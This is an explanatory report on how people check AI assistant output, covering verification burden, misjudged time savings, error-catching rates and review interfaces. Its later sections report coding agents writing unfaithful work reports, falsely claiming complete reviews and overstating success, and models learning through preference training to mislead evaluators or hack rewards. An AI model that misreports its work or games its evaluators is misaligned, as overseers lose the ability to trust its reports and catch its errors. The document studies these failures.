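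Overseeing AI and handing work over to it place different demands on people, so both findings can be true of the same person. Someone may be glad to stop copying figures between spreadsheets but exhausted by supervising several tools at once. The survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue, because people who oversee a lot of AI may have more demanding jobs. It does suggest that 40 minutes of checking might tire the homeowner more than 40 minutes of ordinary reading, a difference the time model doesn't include.

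Accountability can add to the strain. Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began introducing AI. They found that verification became a burden when people had to reconstruct enough understanding to answer for code they hadn't written. Few of them opposed AI, so dislike of the technology can't explain their complaints. The interviews come from one company that was actively promoting AI, and pressure to use it made the strain worse.

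### When someone else has to check

Sometimes one person saves time with an assistant and another has to check the result. BetterUp Labs, the research arm of a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States in August and September 2025. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* defines "workslop" as AI-generated content that looks good but lacks substance, such as lengthy reports, overly condensed summaries and code without context. A colleague who receives such material may have to do the missing synthesis as well as the checking.

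Forty percent of surveyed workers said they had received workslop in the previous month, and respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work content they received, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. About 40% of it passed between peers, 18% went from staff to their managers, and 16% went from managers to their staff, according to Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*.

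BetterUp estimates that each case of workslop takes about two hours to resolve and that workslop costs $186 per employee per month, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. The two amounts agree only if the $186 applies only to the 40% of employees who receive workslop. If it applied to everyone, the yearly cost would be more than $22 million.

More seriously, most of the two hours may have nothing to do with AI. AB Magazine, an accountancy publication, gives the time as nearly two hours, only about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. People have always had to interpret and correct their colleagues' work. If the dollar estimates are based on the full two hours, they overstate the cost of AI by a factor of about six. Workers also reported the times and judged what counted as workslop from memory, and BetterUp sells a product that it presents as a solution.

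Even 20 minutes can matter when many people receive the same document. If the sender saves 28 minutes, as in the heating example, the company gains 8 minutes when one colleague loses 20 but loses 72 when five colleagues do, and the sender notices only the time saved. *AI Debt*, a paper on the hidden downsides of AI at work, recommends measuring time across the whole workflow because the people who create extra work often aren't the ones who have to do it.

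The same problem affects people who receive AI-assisted work from strangers. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had temporarily stopped accepting reports of errors in his books because readers using AI were producing them faster than he could check them. A correct report is useful to Knuth, but he has to read the others to find it.

Organisations can also save time by having one person check material that many people will use. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-generated materials in a university course, favours having a named tutor check the materials before release rather than leaving this to students. The advantage is greatest in large introductory courses, where students' preparation varies most and checking takes the least tutor time per student. If a check takes 40 minutes and 200 students use the material, one tutor's check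 replaces up to 133 hours of separate checking. The study recommends recording how long tutors spend and how much they change, so that universities can notice a decline in checking before it affects students. It also says universities must count this time as paid work.

### When checking is cheap

Checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some trial and error, but confirming that 89 × 97 is correct takes one multiplication. A traveller can check a proposed train connection against the timetable without repeating the search for a route. In such cases, checking takes little effort however the assistant reached its answer, and an account of its work would only give the user more to read.

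*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues that the verification burden is lighter in software engineering than in healthcare because automated tests do much of the checking. A programmer can run the tests in seconds and look at the code only when one fails. But tests cover only what someone thought to test. MIT Sloan notes that people still try to fill the gap by reviewing AI-written code line by line, that this is becoming less workable as the volume of code grows, and that companies often release the code anyway.

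Asking an AI tool to check its own work is less dependable than running a test. In *The Checking Problem*, self-verification cut the share of output needing human review only from 49% to 44%, made responses take 2.3 times as long, and was the only arrangement that exceeded the permitted error rate. A more capable model might do better, but a test that can show an answer is wrong without relying on the tool's judgement still gives the user a much better reason to stop checking.

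The heating recommendation has no such test. The homeowner can measure her radiators and look up electricity prices, but she won't know whether the heat pump was the right choice until she has lived with it for a winter or two. The ease of checking is therefore a strong reply to the complaint about verification burden only for tasks with a quick and reliable test of the result. Advice, forecasts and summaries of conflicting evidence mostly don't have such a test.

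### Proofs that machines can check

Mathematics ought to be the best case for this reply, because a computer can check an entire proof. Someone translates the theorem and its proof into a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the ones before it. This works equally well on proofs by people and by AI. Checking the reasoning for gaps, which once took expert referees months or years, then takes almost no human time.

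Celik and Al-Hashimi note that a formal check by computer establishes that a proof supports the encoded statement, but people must still judge whether that statement faithfully represents the original problem. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the encoded definition of a prime accidentally included all odd numbers, a proof checker would accept a one-line proof, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Checking the encoded statement is quick compared with reading a long proof, but it requires someone who understands the problem.

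People also have to work out what a proof contributes. Celik and Al-Hashimi cite OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Many AI agents searched for the proof largely on their own, while human researchers set objectives, allocated resources and consolidated the intermediate findings. Mathematicians were still working through the long manuscript a month later, when OpenAI released more than 700 further AI-generated manuscripts on 372 families of problems. The new manuscripts were at different stages of verification, and some later needed revision or withdrawal.

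The burden depends on what the reader wants from the result. An engineer who needs only to know that a theorem is true can read the statement and confirm that a proof checker accepted the proof. A mathematician who wants to adapt the method to another problem has to understand why it works, and a teacher has to be able to explain it. For them, a correct but unexplained proof is like the heating recommendation that takes 40 minutes to rebuild. They can trust the result, but they still have to reconstruct the idea behind it. Even if a computer had confirmed every line of the 700 manuscripts, a mathematician who took a week to understand each one would need more than thirteen years to finish.

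## Why users may not notice the extra effort

The work of using an assistant is easier to overlook than a week spent on a mathematical proof, because much of it consists of wording a prompt, skimming a reply and comparing the reply with what one already knows. The critic argues that users do this work without noticing, but few studies have compared how much effort people feel they are making with measured effort.

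### Reading code with a probe on the arm

The closest study is by White and colleagues, who asked 20 novice computer science students to read six Java programs of about 30 to 70 lines each. For three of the programs, the students could consult Gemini on a second screen. After a few minutes, they lost access to Gemini and answered four multiple-choice questions about the code, which they could still see.

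Throughout the reading and the quiz, the students also did the detection-response task, pressing a button on the thumb whenever a small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated. Slower presses indicate higher load. White and colleagues treated presses within a tenth of a second as accidents and delays of more than 2.5 seconds as misses, which left 8,048 responses to analyse.

Typing could have biased the comparison, because the students typed only when they had Gemini, and a student with both hands on the keyboard is physically slower to press the button. An experimenter therefore marked every period of typing, checked the marks against screen recordings and removed the responses made during those periods (2.6% of all responses). Leaving them in would have raised the estimated slowdown from 11.2% to 13.5%.

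With typing excluded, reaction times were 11.2% longer on the tasks with AI. A student who normally pressed after half a second would press about 0.06 seconds later. The gap was 12.7% during reading and 6.93% during the quiz, when nobody had Gemini or typed. Yet the students' ratings of workload and difficulty did not change significantly.

White and colleagues conclude that the students did not perceive the extra load. The evidence for the load itself is stronger than the evidence that the students did not feel it. The reaction times come from thousands of presses, but each student rated each task only once, for about 120 ratings in all, so the ratings could easily miss a small difference. The students also gave their ratings after the quiz, when the reading was no longer fresh. The lack of a significant change in the ratings therefore does not show that the students felt no extra effort.

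The slower reactions in the quiz are also open to interpretation. The researchers suggest that Gemini's explanations replaced some of the step-by-step tracing that helps people understand a program, so the students began the quiz with a weaker grasp of it. If so, some of them may have been slower because they were doing the reading they had put off earlier, since the code was still in front of them.

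The quiz scores don't show whether the extra attention was worthwhile. The averages were almost identical, at 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without, and students got full marks on at least half the tasks in both conditions. Scores this high left little room for improvement, so a benefit might still appear on harder code.

Most students described using Gemini as a guide and checking what it told them against the code. Roughly a quarter read its explanations instead of the code. At least one student did notice the extra effort, complaining of spending longer on the AI's excessive text and missing vital information that the code would have given. Half of the students had rarely or never used such tools before, and all had to switch between two screens, so practised users with an assistant built into their programming software might need less extra effort.

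### The speedup illusion

On simpler tasks, people report that AI makes the work easier, but they overestimate how much time it saves. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 1,237 adults in the United States. One group of 401 predicted how long tasks would take. Another group of 836 did the tasks, alone or with GPT-4o, while a hidden timer ran. A few people took part in both groups.

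Each of the 24 tasks took less than five minutes. The tasks covered finding information, processing it, explaining procedures, and writing or editing, and included naming an Olympic medallist, giving instructions for boiling an egg and summarising a long article. About 68 people completed each task in each condition. The researchers discarded wrong or careless answers, so they compared how long people took to produce an acceptable one.

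People predicted that AI would save them an average of 68.5 seconds per task, but that help from a highly intelligent person would save only 17.1 seconds. Their predictions for working alone were accurate on average, but the tasks took 57.8 seconds longer with AI than they had predicted. Completion times with and without AI did not differ significantly.

AI saved more time on some tasks than this average suggests. It saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and no detectable time on the easy ones. Yu and colleagues also compared times for each task and found that AI made people significantly faster at only three: finding ten other words for "enjoy", summarising a long article and editing a long text.

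On a logic problem, people expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but those who used it took nearly two minutes longer. (The paper is inconsistent about this result, because its chart of all 24 tasks shows only three significant differences.) GPT-4o tended to answer with wordy explanations full of logical symbols, and people spent almost two minutes longer dealing with its replies than writing their prompts. One user asked for a summary in simpler terms. The assistant had done the reasoning, but the way it presented the answer took extra effort to understand.

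On tasks that involved processing and synthesising information, people spent 33 seconds longer on prompting than on what they did after the reply. The model responded in under three seconds. Some people had also done most of the work before asking for help. One read an article, described it from memory and asked GPT-4o to expand the description.

AI rarely saved time, but it reduced reported effort. Effort ratings were an average of 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale, and the reduction was significant for 15 of the 24 tasks. Time and effort were only weakly correlated (0.26). Copying the task straight into the chat saved no significant time but lowered reported effort slightly further, perhaps because composing a prompt is a large part of the work.

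Yu and colleagues suggest that people expect AI to save time whenever it saves effort, because a task that feels easy also feels short. The study is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it directly, because most of the people who made the predictions didn't rate their effort. For the same reason, it can't show that users misjudge how long the work took once they have finished. Someone who used GPT-4o on the logic problem may have known that it took too long.

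The study also did not measure attention, with a probe or otherwise. The lower ratings may reflect a reduction in effort. If so, the task took people just as long but was easier, which is a benefit, though not the one they expected.

### Developers who believed they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR questioned programmers after they had done the work to see whether they still misjudged the time it took. The sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks in large, mature software projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a task typically took about two hours. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code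 editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

The main result is a percentage change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The raw averages showed a 34% slowdown, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Adjusting for this reduced the slowdown to 19%, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%.

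Before each task, the developers forecast how long it would take with and without AI. On average, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut their time by 20%. But for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they needed 119 minutes with it, not the 80 they believed. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38%.

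The developers were this wrong even though they logged their own working times. For tasks that had both logs and screen recordings, the two gave nearly the same slowdown. But a developer did each task only once, so the log for a task done with AI could not show how long it would have taken without AI. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer than others, but they misjudged how working with AI compared with working without it. Similarly, the homeowner can time an evening's work with an assistant, but she can't see how long it would have taken her alone.

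The recordings also show that, with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, 4% waiting for it, and some writing prompts. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one reported wasting at least an hour on an attempt he then threw away. Their screens were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time, which may not have felt like work.

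Becker and colleagues considered whether the developers were trading speed for ease. One developer said working with AI felt like less effort, while another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, so they probably got something from it besides the time they wrongly believed they had saved. The trial establishes that developers failed to notice lost time, but the researchers did not measure effort systematically.

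### What changed with newer tools

The 19% slowdown comes from a trial of early-2025 tools, used by developers who already knew their projects extremely well. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the 10 developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (range: 38% less to 9% more). Among the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less (range: 15% less to 9% more).

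These figures probably understate the benefit, because the experiment tended to miss the people and tasks that gain most from AI. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR (2026) concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

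Models have improved a lot since then. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and asked them to speed up a program for training AI. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it doesn't show how much time AI saves in total.

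The 19% slowdown therefore shouldn't be assumed to apply to programmers today. People may still misjudge how much AI helps them, but recent evidence on this is thin. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI as without it, possibly because AI makes it quick to build things that matter little, such as an interactive chart that a researcher would otherwise have skipped. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial.

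The survey did not measure task times that could be compared with these answers. METR's own 2025 trial is the only study it knows of that collected both beliefs and measured times from the same developers.

People can also lower their estimates of how much time AI saves them. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. Developers may have started to count the time they spend on corrections, or may have become used to the savings. The tools are unlikely to have got worse, since models improved over that year.

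### Why the results can differ

The three main studies may seem to disagree about whether AI makes work harder, but they measured different things on different tasks.

| Study | Task | Measured | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues | Understanding short programs | Reactions 11.2% slower with AI | No detectable change in workload |
| Yu and colleagues | Everyday tasks of under five minutes | No significant overall difference in time | Less effort with AI |
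| Becker and colleagues (2025) | Real programming tasks of about two hours | 19% more time with AI | Believed they took 20% less time |

A task can demand more attention per minute but take less time, or the reverse. As a rough illustration, suppose total effort is average demand per minute times the number of minutes. If AI makes each minute 11% more demanding but shortens a task from 30 minutes to 20, total effort falls from 30 units to about 22. If it makes each minute 20% less demanding but the task takes 19% longer, total effort falls by about 5%. Reaction times don't convert directly into units of effort, but the example shows why neither a slower reaction nor a longer task proves that someone worked harder overall. White and colleagues set minimum and maximum reading times, so their experiment could not show whether AI would have let students finish much sooner.

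The purpose of the task also matters. The students had to understand the code well enough to answer questions without help, so Gemini's explanation was one more thing to read and compare. Most people in the study by Yu and colleagues only had to submit an acceptable answer, and GPT-4o could often supply one. Homeowners who accept a recommendation are more like these participants, unless they have to defend it to a sceptical spouse and so need to understand it as the students did.

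Impressions and measurements also differ in research on programming. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of AI coding assistants, found that studies of perceived productivity report more positive results than studies that measure productivity objectively. The review warns against treating the two as interchangeable, because people may feel productive for reasons other than speed.

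### Hidden, shifted or welcome

Effort is hidden if a person doesn't realise they are working harder or longer with an assistant than they would without it. Two other situations can be mistaken for this.

The effort may have shifted to another time or another person. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. AI raised coding productivity, but the firms' output did not rise to match. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A programmer may therefore be right to report saving time, even if the reviewer notices extra work.

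Users may also welcome the effort. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers who used GitHub Copilot, 86% were satisfied with it, although about 60% said it saved them less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied while saving only 30 minutes a week. These engineers did not think the tool saved them much time, but they liked it for other reasons, such as the solutions it suggested.

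A convincing test for hidden effort would have to cover the whole job, including prompting, checking and any later repairs by colleagues. The same people would do comparable tasks with and without AI, in random order, while researchers recorded task times and reaction times and asked about effort right after each stage. The researchers would also have to show that the ratings can detect an increase of the relevant size, which they could do by adding a counting exercise that slows reactions by the same 11%. If people reported more effort with the counting exercise but not with the assistant, the extra effort of using the assistant would be unusually hard to notice. If they reported no increase in either case, the questionnaire would not be sensitive enough to show whether that was true.

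The researchers could then separate hidden effort from welcome effort by showing people their own results and letting them choose whether to use the assistant for the next task. Those who stop using it would not have accepted the extra effort had they known about it, while those who continue presumably find the help worth it.

Even that experiment would compare AI with no AI, as White and colleagues and the 2025 trial did. To find out whether assistants leave synthesis to users without users noticing, researchers would have to vary the assistant's answer. Half of a group of homeowners would get descriptions of three heating systems, and the other half would get the same facts with a comparison and a recommendation. The claim would have good support if the first group made equally sound decisions and reported no more effort than the second, but took longer and reacted more slowly while deciding.

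## How the division of work affects error-catching

Extra effort that a user doesn't notice is a modest cost if the decision turns out well. It becomes a serious one if it leads people to approve mistakes. Measuring oversight quality takes two rates:

- acceptance rate = correct outputs accepted ÷ all correct outputs
- catch rate = incorrect outputs caught ÷ all incorrect outputs

Overall accuracy, the share of all outputs that a person judges correctly, combines the two. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, 90 of them correctly, and three people review the answers.

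| Reviewer | Correct answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers caught (of 10) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 90% |
| Checks quickly | 85 (94%) | 3 (30%) | 88% |
| Checks carefully | 80 (89%) | 8 (80%) | 88% |

The person who approves everything scores highest but catches no errors. The other two tie, although one catches more than twice as many errors as the other. The score becomes more misleading as assistants improve, because someone who approves everything scores 99% when 99 out of 100 answers are right. A high catch rate isn't enough either, since someone who rejects every answer catches every error.

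### Short, medium and long explanations

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the length of an explanation affects how well people judge it. The researchers gave 24 people, mostly professionals, 15 items adapted from a standard test of critical thinking. One item asks whether a statement about free speech depends on a particular assumption. Participants read GPT-5's step-by-step analysis and its yes-or-no conclusion, then judged whether the answer was correct. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers left the reasoning unchanged but made the conclusion wrong.

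| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: estimated chance of catching it | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| AI right: estimated chance of accepting it | 71% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

*Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.*

Explanation length seemed to matter mainly when the AI was wrong, and medium explanations did best. But the intervals overlap, and the seven wrong answers were split among three length groups, an average of just over two per group. One unusually easy item could account for much of the medium group's advantage.

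The researchers also sorted GPT-5's answers into thirds by length rather than setting the lengths themselves. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, so even the longest was well under half the length of the average ChatGPT reply in the company valuation that Lepine and colleagues studied. The experiment therefore can't show how long an ordinary answer should be.

Because the errors were only in the conclusions, participants could find one by comparing the last line with the reasoning above it. Some noticed the mismatch, and one described "a switch at the end". Still, participants in the short and long groups accepted most of the wrong conclusions, even though the explanations contradicted them. A mistake in the middle of the reasoning might be harder to find if the conclusion follows from it.

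### Explanations laid out for checking

The layout of an explanation can also help people find errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned university students to one of four layouts and analysed the results of 125 students. One layout was plain text. The others showed the same reasoning as highlighted steps, lines resembling a computer program, or a diagram of linked steps. These three had buttons for moving through the solution, a summary of the problem beside it, and a colour for each quantity.

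Each student judged ten solutions to school maths problems. Nine contained an error, and students who called a solution wrong had to say which step was at fault.

| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

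Students were more accurate on both measures with each of the three interactive layouts than with plain text. The time they took did not differ significantly between any two layouts, so they caught more errors without spending noticeably longer.

The first column gives almost no information about whether students accept correct output. Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called everything wrong would have scored 90%, better than any of the groups. The second column is stronger evidence, because a student can't identify the faulty step through general suspicion alone. The paper also probably contains a reporting error, since it gives exactly the same test statistic for the overall differences in accuracy, in finding the faulty step and in time. The separate comparisons with plain text have different figures.

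The assistant did the same amount of synthesis in every layout. The interactive versions mostly reduced extraneous load, since students could see where a number came from without rereading the problem. People can therefore get better at catching errors without doing more of the synthesis themselves, at least when each step is as easy to check as a line of school arithmetic.

### Questions before the answer

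An assistant can also share the work by asking about the user's preferences before it combines the material. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects the user's review of the answer. Each of the 180 participants was given three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. The assistant asked half of them two questions before answering and answered the rest straight away.

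Every participant received one answer that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one of them. In the smart-lock task, for example, the user needed the lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. A faulty answer followed the user's choice but recommended an installation that would take two weeks. Participants could find the error by comparing the roughly 200-word answer with a list of requirements that stayed on screen.

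People who had answered questions accepted more answers, both correct and wrong. They approved 76% of correct answers unchanged, compared with 61% in the other group, and 52% of wrong answers, compared with 39%. They also reviewed faster, averaging 55.0 seconds instead of 80.7.

If every request to change a wrong answer counts as a catch, the questions raised the acceptance rate for right answers from 61% to 76% and lowered the catch rate for wrong answers from 61% to 48%. Two-thirds of the answers in the experiment were wrong, so overall accuracy would fall from 61% to 57%. If the assistant were right 90% of the time, the same changes would raise overall accuracy from 61% to 73%, and the questions would appear to have improved oversight.

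But people also ask for changes as a matter of taste. Requests based on preference fell from 19% to 11% of answers when the assistant had asked questions, so people approved more answers partly because the answers suited them better. The share of people who named the planted error, a stricter test, fell from 38% to 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that questions shorten people's review is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make people miss more errors.

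More worryingly, participants who answered questions accepted 60% of the answers whose error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, but only 43% of those with an error elsewhere. They named the error in 23% and 37% of cases respectively. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes the topic feel settled, or that a passage tailored to the user's choice looks carefully considered, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. These participants also felt less need to double-check, although they didn't report significantly more trust in the assistant. A homeowner who said where she wanted the heat pump might see it in the right place and overlook that it exceeds her budget.

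### Too tired to check, or unable to see

There are two opposed arguments about how the division of work leads people to approve errors. According to the first, leaving synthesis to users exhausts them:

1. Checking takes attention, and people have a limited amount of it.
2. Selecting, comparing and condensing material uses the same attention.
3. An answer that leaves this work to the user therefore leaves less attention for checking.
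4. People who are short of attention rely on easy signs of quality, such as fluent writing or a passed test.
5. Many wrong answers show the same signs, so people approve them.

The first two premises fit what psychologists know about working memory. For the fourth, *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research from several professions but adds no new measurements. It describes clinicians who stop responding to warnings after receiving too many, and users who approve output automatically when explanations overwhelm them.

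The third premise is the weakest. Synthesis uses users' attention, but it also reduces the checking they still have to do, so whether they end up better or worse at checking depends on which effect is larger. Exhaustion also can't explain why participants in the experiment by Friedman and colleagues did so badly with the shortest explanations.

The second argument blames the finished summary:

1. A summary leaves out most of the material behind it.
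2. The omitted material sometimes contains the only sign of an error.
3. Nothing in the summary marks the gap, so the reader has no reason to look there.
4. An answer that seems complete also makes further checking feel unnecessary.
5. People therefore approve errors that they had no way of seeing.

The first premise is true of any summary, and the shorter reviews in the clarifying-question experiment give some support to the fourth. The second and third depend on how well the assistant writes the summary, because the assistant can state what it assumed, what it couldn't find and what it left out. They also depend on the reader. A heating engineer would notice that a recommendation never mentions the radiators, but the homeowner might not.

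Both arguments could be true of the same person on the same day, but the first is a reason to give people less material and the second is a reason to give them more.

### What a coding agent's final report leaves out

A coding agent is an AI program that does programming work on its own, editing files and running commands, sometimes for hours. When it finishes, it writes a short report. If the agent made a mistake, the report may show no sign of it, and a developer who reads the full record of the work may be too tired to notice it.

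Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much information is lost in coding agents' reports. They recorded agents working on 37 software problems and prepared 4,799 questions about what had happened, such as which tests had failed and what risks remained. A model answering these questions scored 52.0% when given the agent's reports, 73.6% when given everything that had appeared on the agent's screen, and 92.7% when given the full record. Even at the end of 30 successful repairs, the model scored 34.8 percentage points lower with the reports than with the full record.

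The readers were models, so human fatigue can't explain the gap. That makes the result good evidence for the claim in the second argument that information goes missing, but it doesn't show how many errors a human reader would miss. A supervisor doesn't need every detail, but a 36-point gap remained on the sampled questions that two models both judged relevant to supervision.

In one case, the agent realised that its work on a web framework carried a risk. With certain customised user accounts, changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other device instead of logging it out. The agent didn't convey this in its reports, so a developer reading them would have had no reason to ask about it.

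Human annotators estimated that 55% to 59% of the lost information concerned things the report mentioned in too little detail, rather than things it left out completely. Adding a bare mention of a missing fact didn't help the reader answer questions about it, but adding the evidence did. When the researchers had the reports rewritten with access to the full record, scores rose by about 8 points at the same total length. Some of the information was therefore lost because the content was poorly chosen, which is a failure of synthesis, and not only because the reports were short.

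### How often the reports are wrong

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports that coding agents wrote in real programming sessions with the records of the work. In 162 reports (37%), the agent made at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support.

The researchers also examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent said it had fixed a database with missing tables. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's new code was discarding every instruction it was supposed to run.

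Dealing with such a problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity, not counting the time the user spent reading and thinking between messages. These averages cover only the problems somebody noticed, so they don't measure the effects of claims that went unchallenged.

A controlled test produced worse results. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files, for example for security problems, and to describe how they had scoped the review. Each set was small enough for the model to handle all at once. A file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it, but 68% of the 1,140 reviews left at least one file unread. The most thorough model, Claude Fable 5, covered every file in only 47 of its 100 reviews.

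Agents misled the user in 80% of the incomplete reviews. They claimed to have read everything in just over half, and in about another quarter they didn't say the review was incomplete. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had covered every file. A developer who believed the false claim would be least likely to recheck these reviews, even though they most needed it.

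Coding agents' admissions of failure seem more dependable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, the record didn't support nine of the agents' reports, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the record. The numbers are small, but developers should probably spend most of their checking time on claims of success.

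### Training that rewards a convincing answer

Preference training is one possible reason why the errors tend to overstate success. If the people or models rating an answer can't tell whether it's correct, training rewards whatever makes it look correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) raised this concern, reporting that preference training could make models more convincing to evaluators without making them more correct. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) cites that paper in its work on reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

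Later experiments found related effects. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that preference training raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but on a set of marketplace tasks it also increased four kinds of misleading language, including empty rhetoric and unverified claims. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding models only for changing people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, such as fabrication. It also found that combining clearer guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that considered how the model persuaded could improve both the model's conduct and its persuasiveness.

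Models that act as judges can have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues describe a system trained to predict the results of an agent's actions. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. These assurances raised the scores it received from a judging model but did not make the predictions more accurate.

A convincing style is bad for oversight because it makes people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as correct ones, so they catch a smaller share of errors. This does not prove that preference training caused the false reports from coding agents.

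### How people review an agent's work

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed people reviewing both long records and summaries. Their three studies each involved 12 employees of a large technology company and used an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser.

In the first study, participants had the agent's detailed record and found it long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

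The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who approved wrong answers often explained that the process looked reasonable. This fits the argument that summaries conceal errors, because a plan can look sensible even when the agent carried out a step badly. But the tasks were different for each kind of summary, so the ranking is tentative.

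For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to the detailed record, which should help with both exhaustion and concealment. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the whole gain came from accepting 24 correct answers instead of 22. People found errors somewhat faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they approved a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed, since some of the marks were wrong.

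*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) followed reviewers' checks step by step as 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks missed. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did more than run the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40. They obtained evidence that could have exposed the defect in 35 cases, but failed to recognise what it meant in five of those.

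One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

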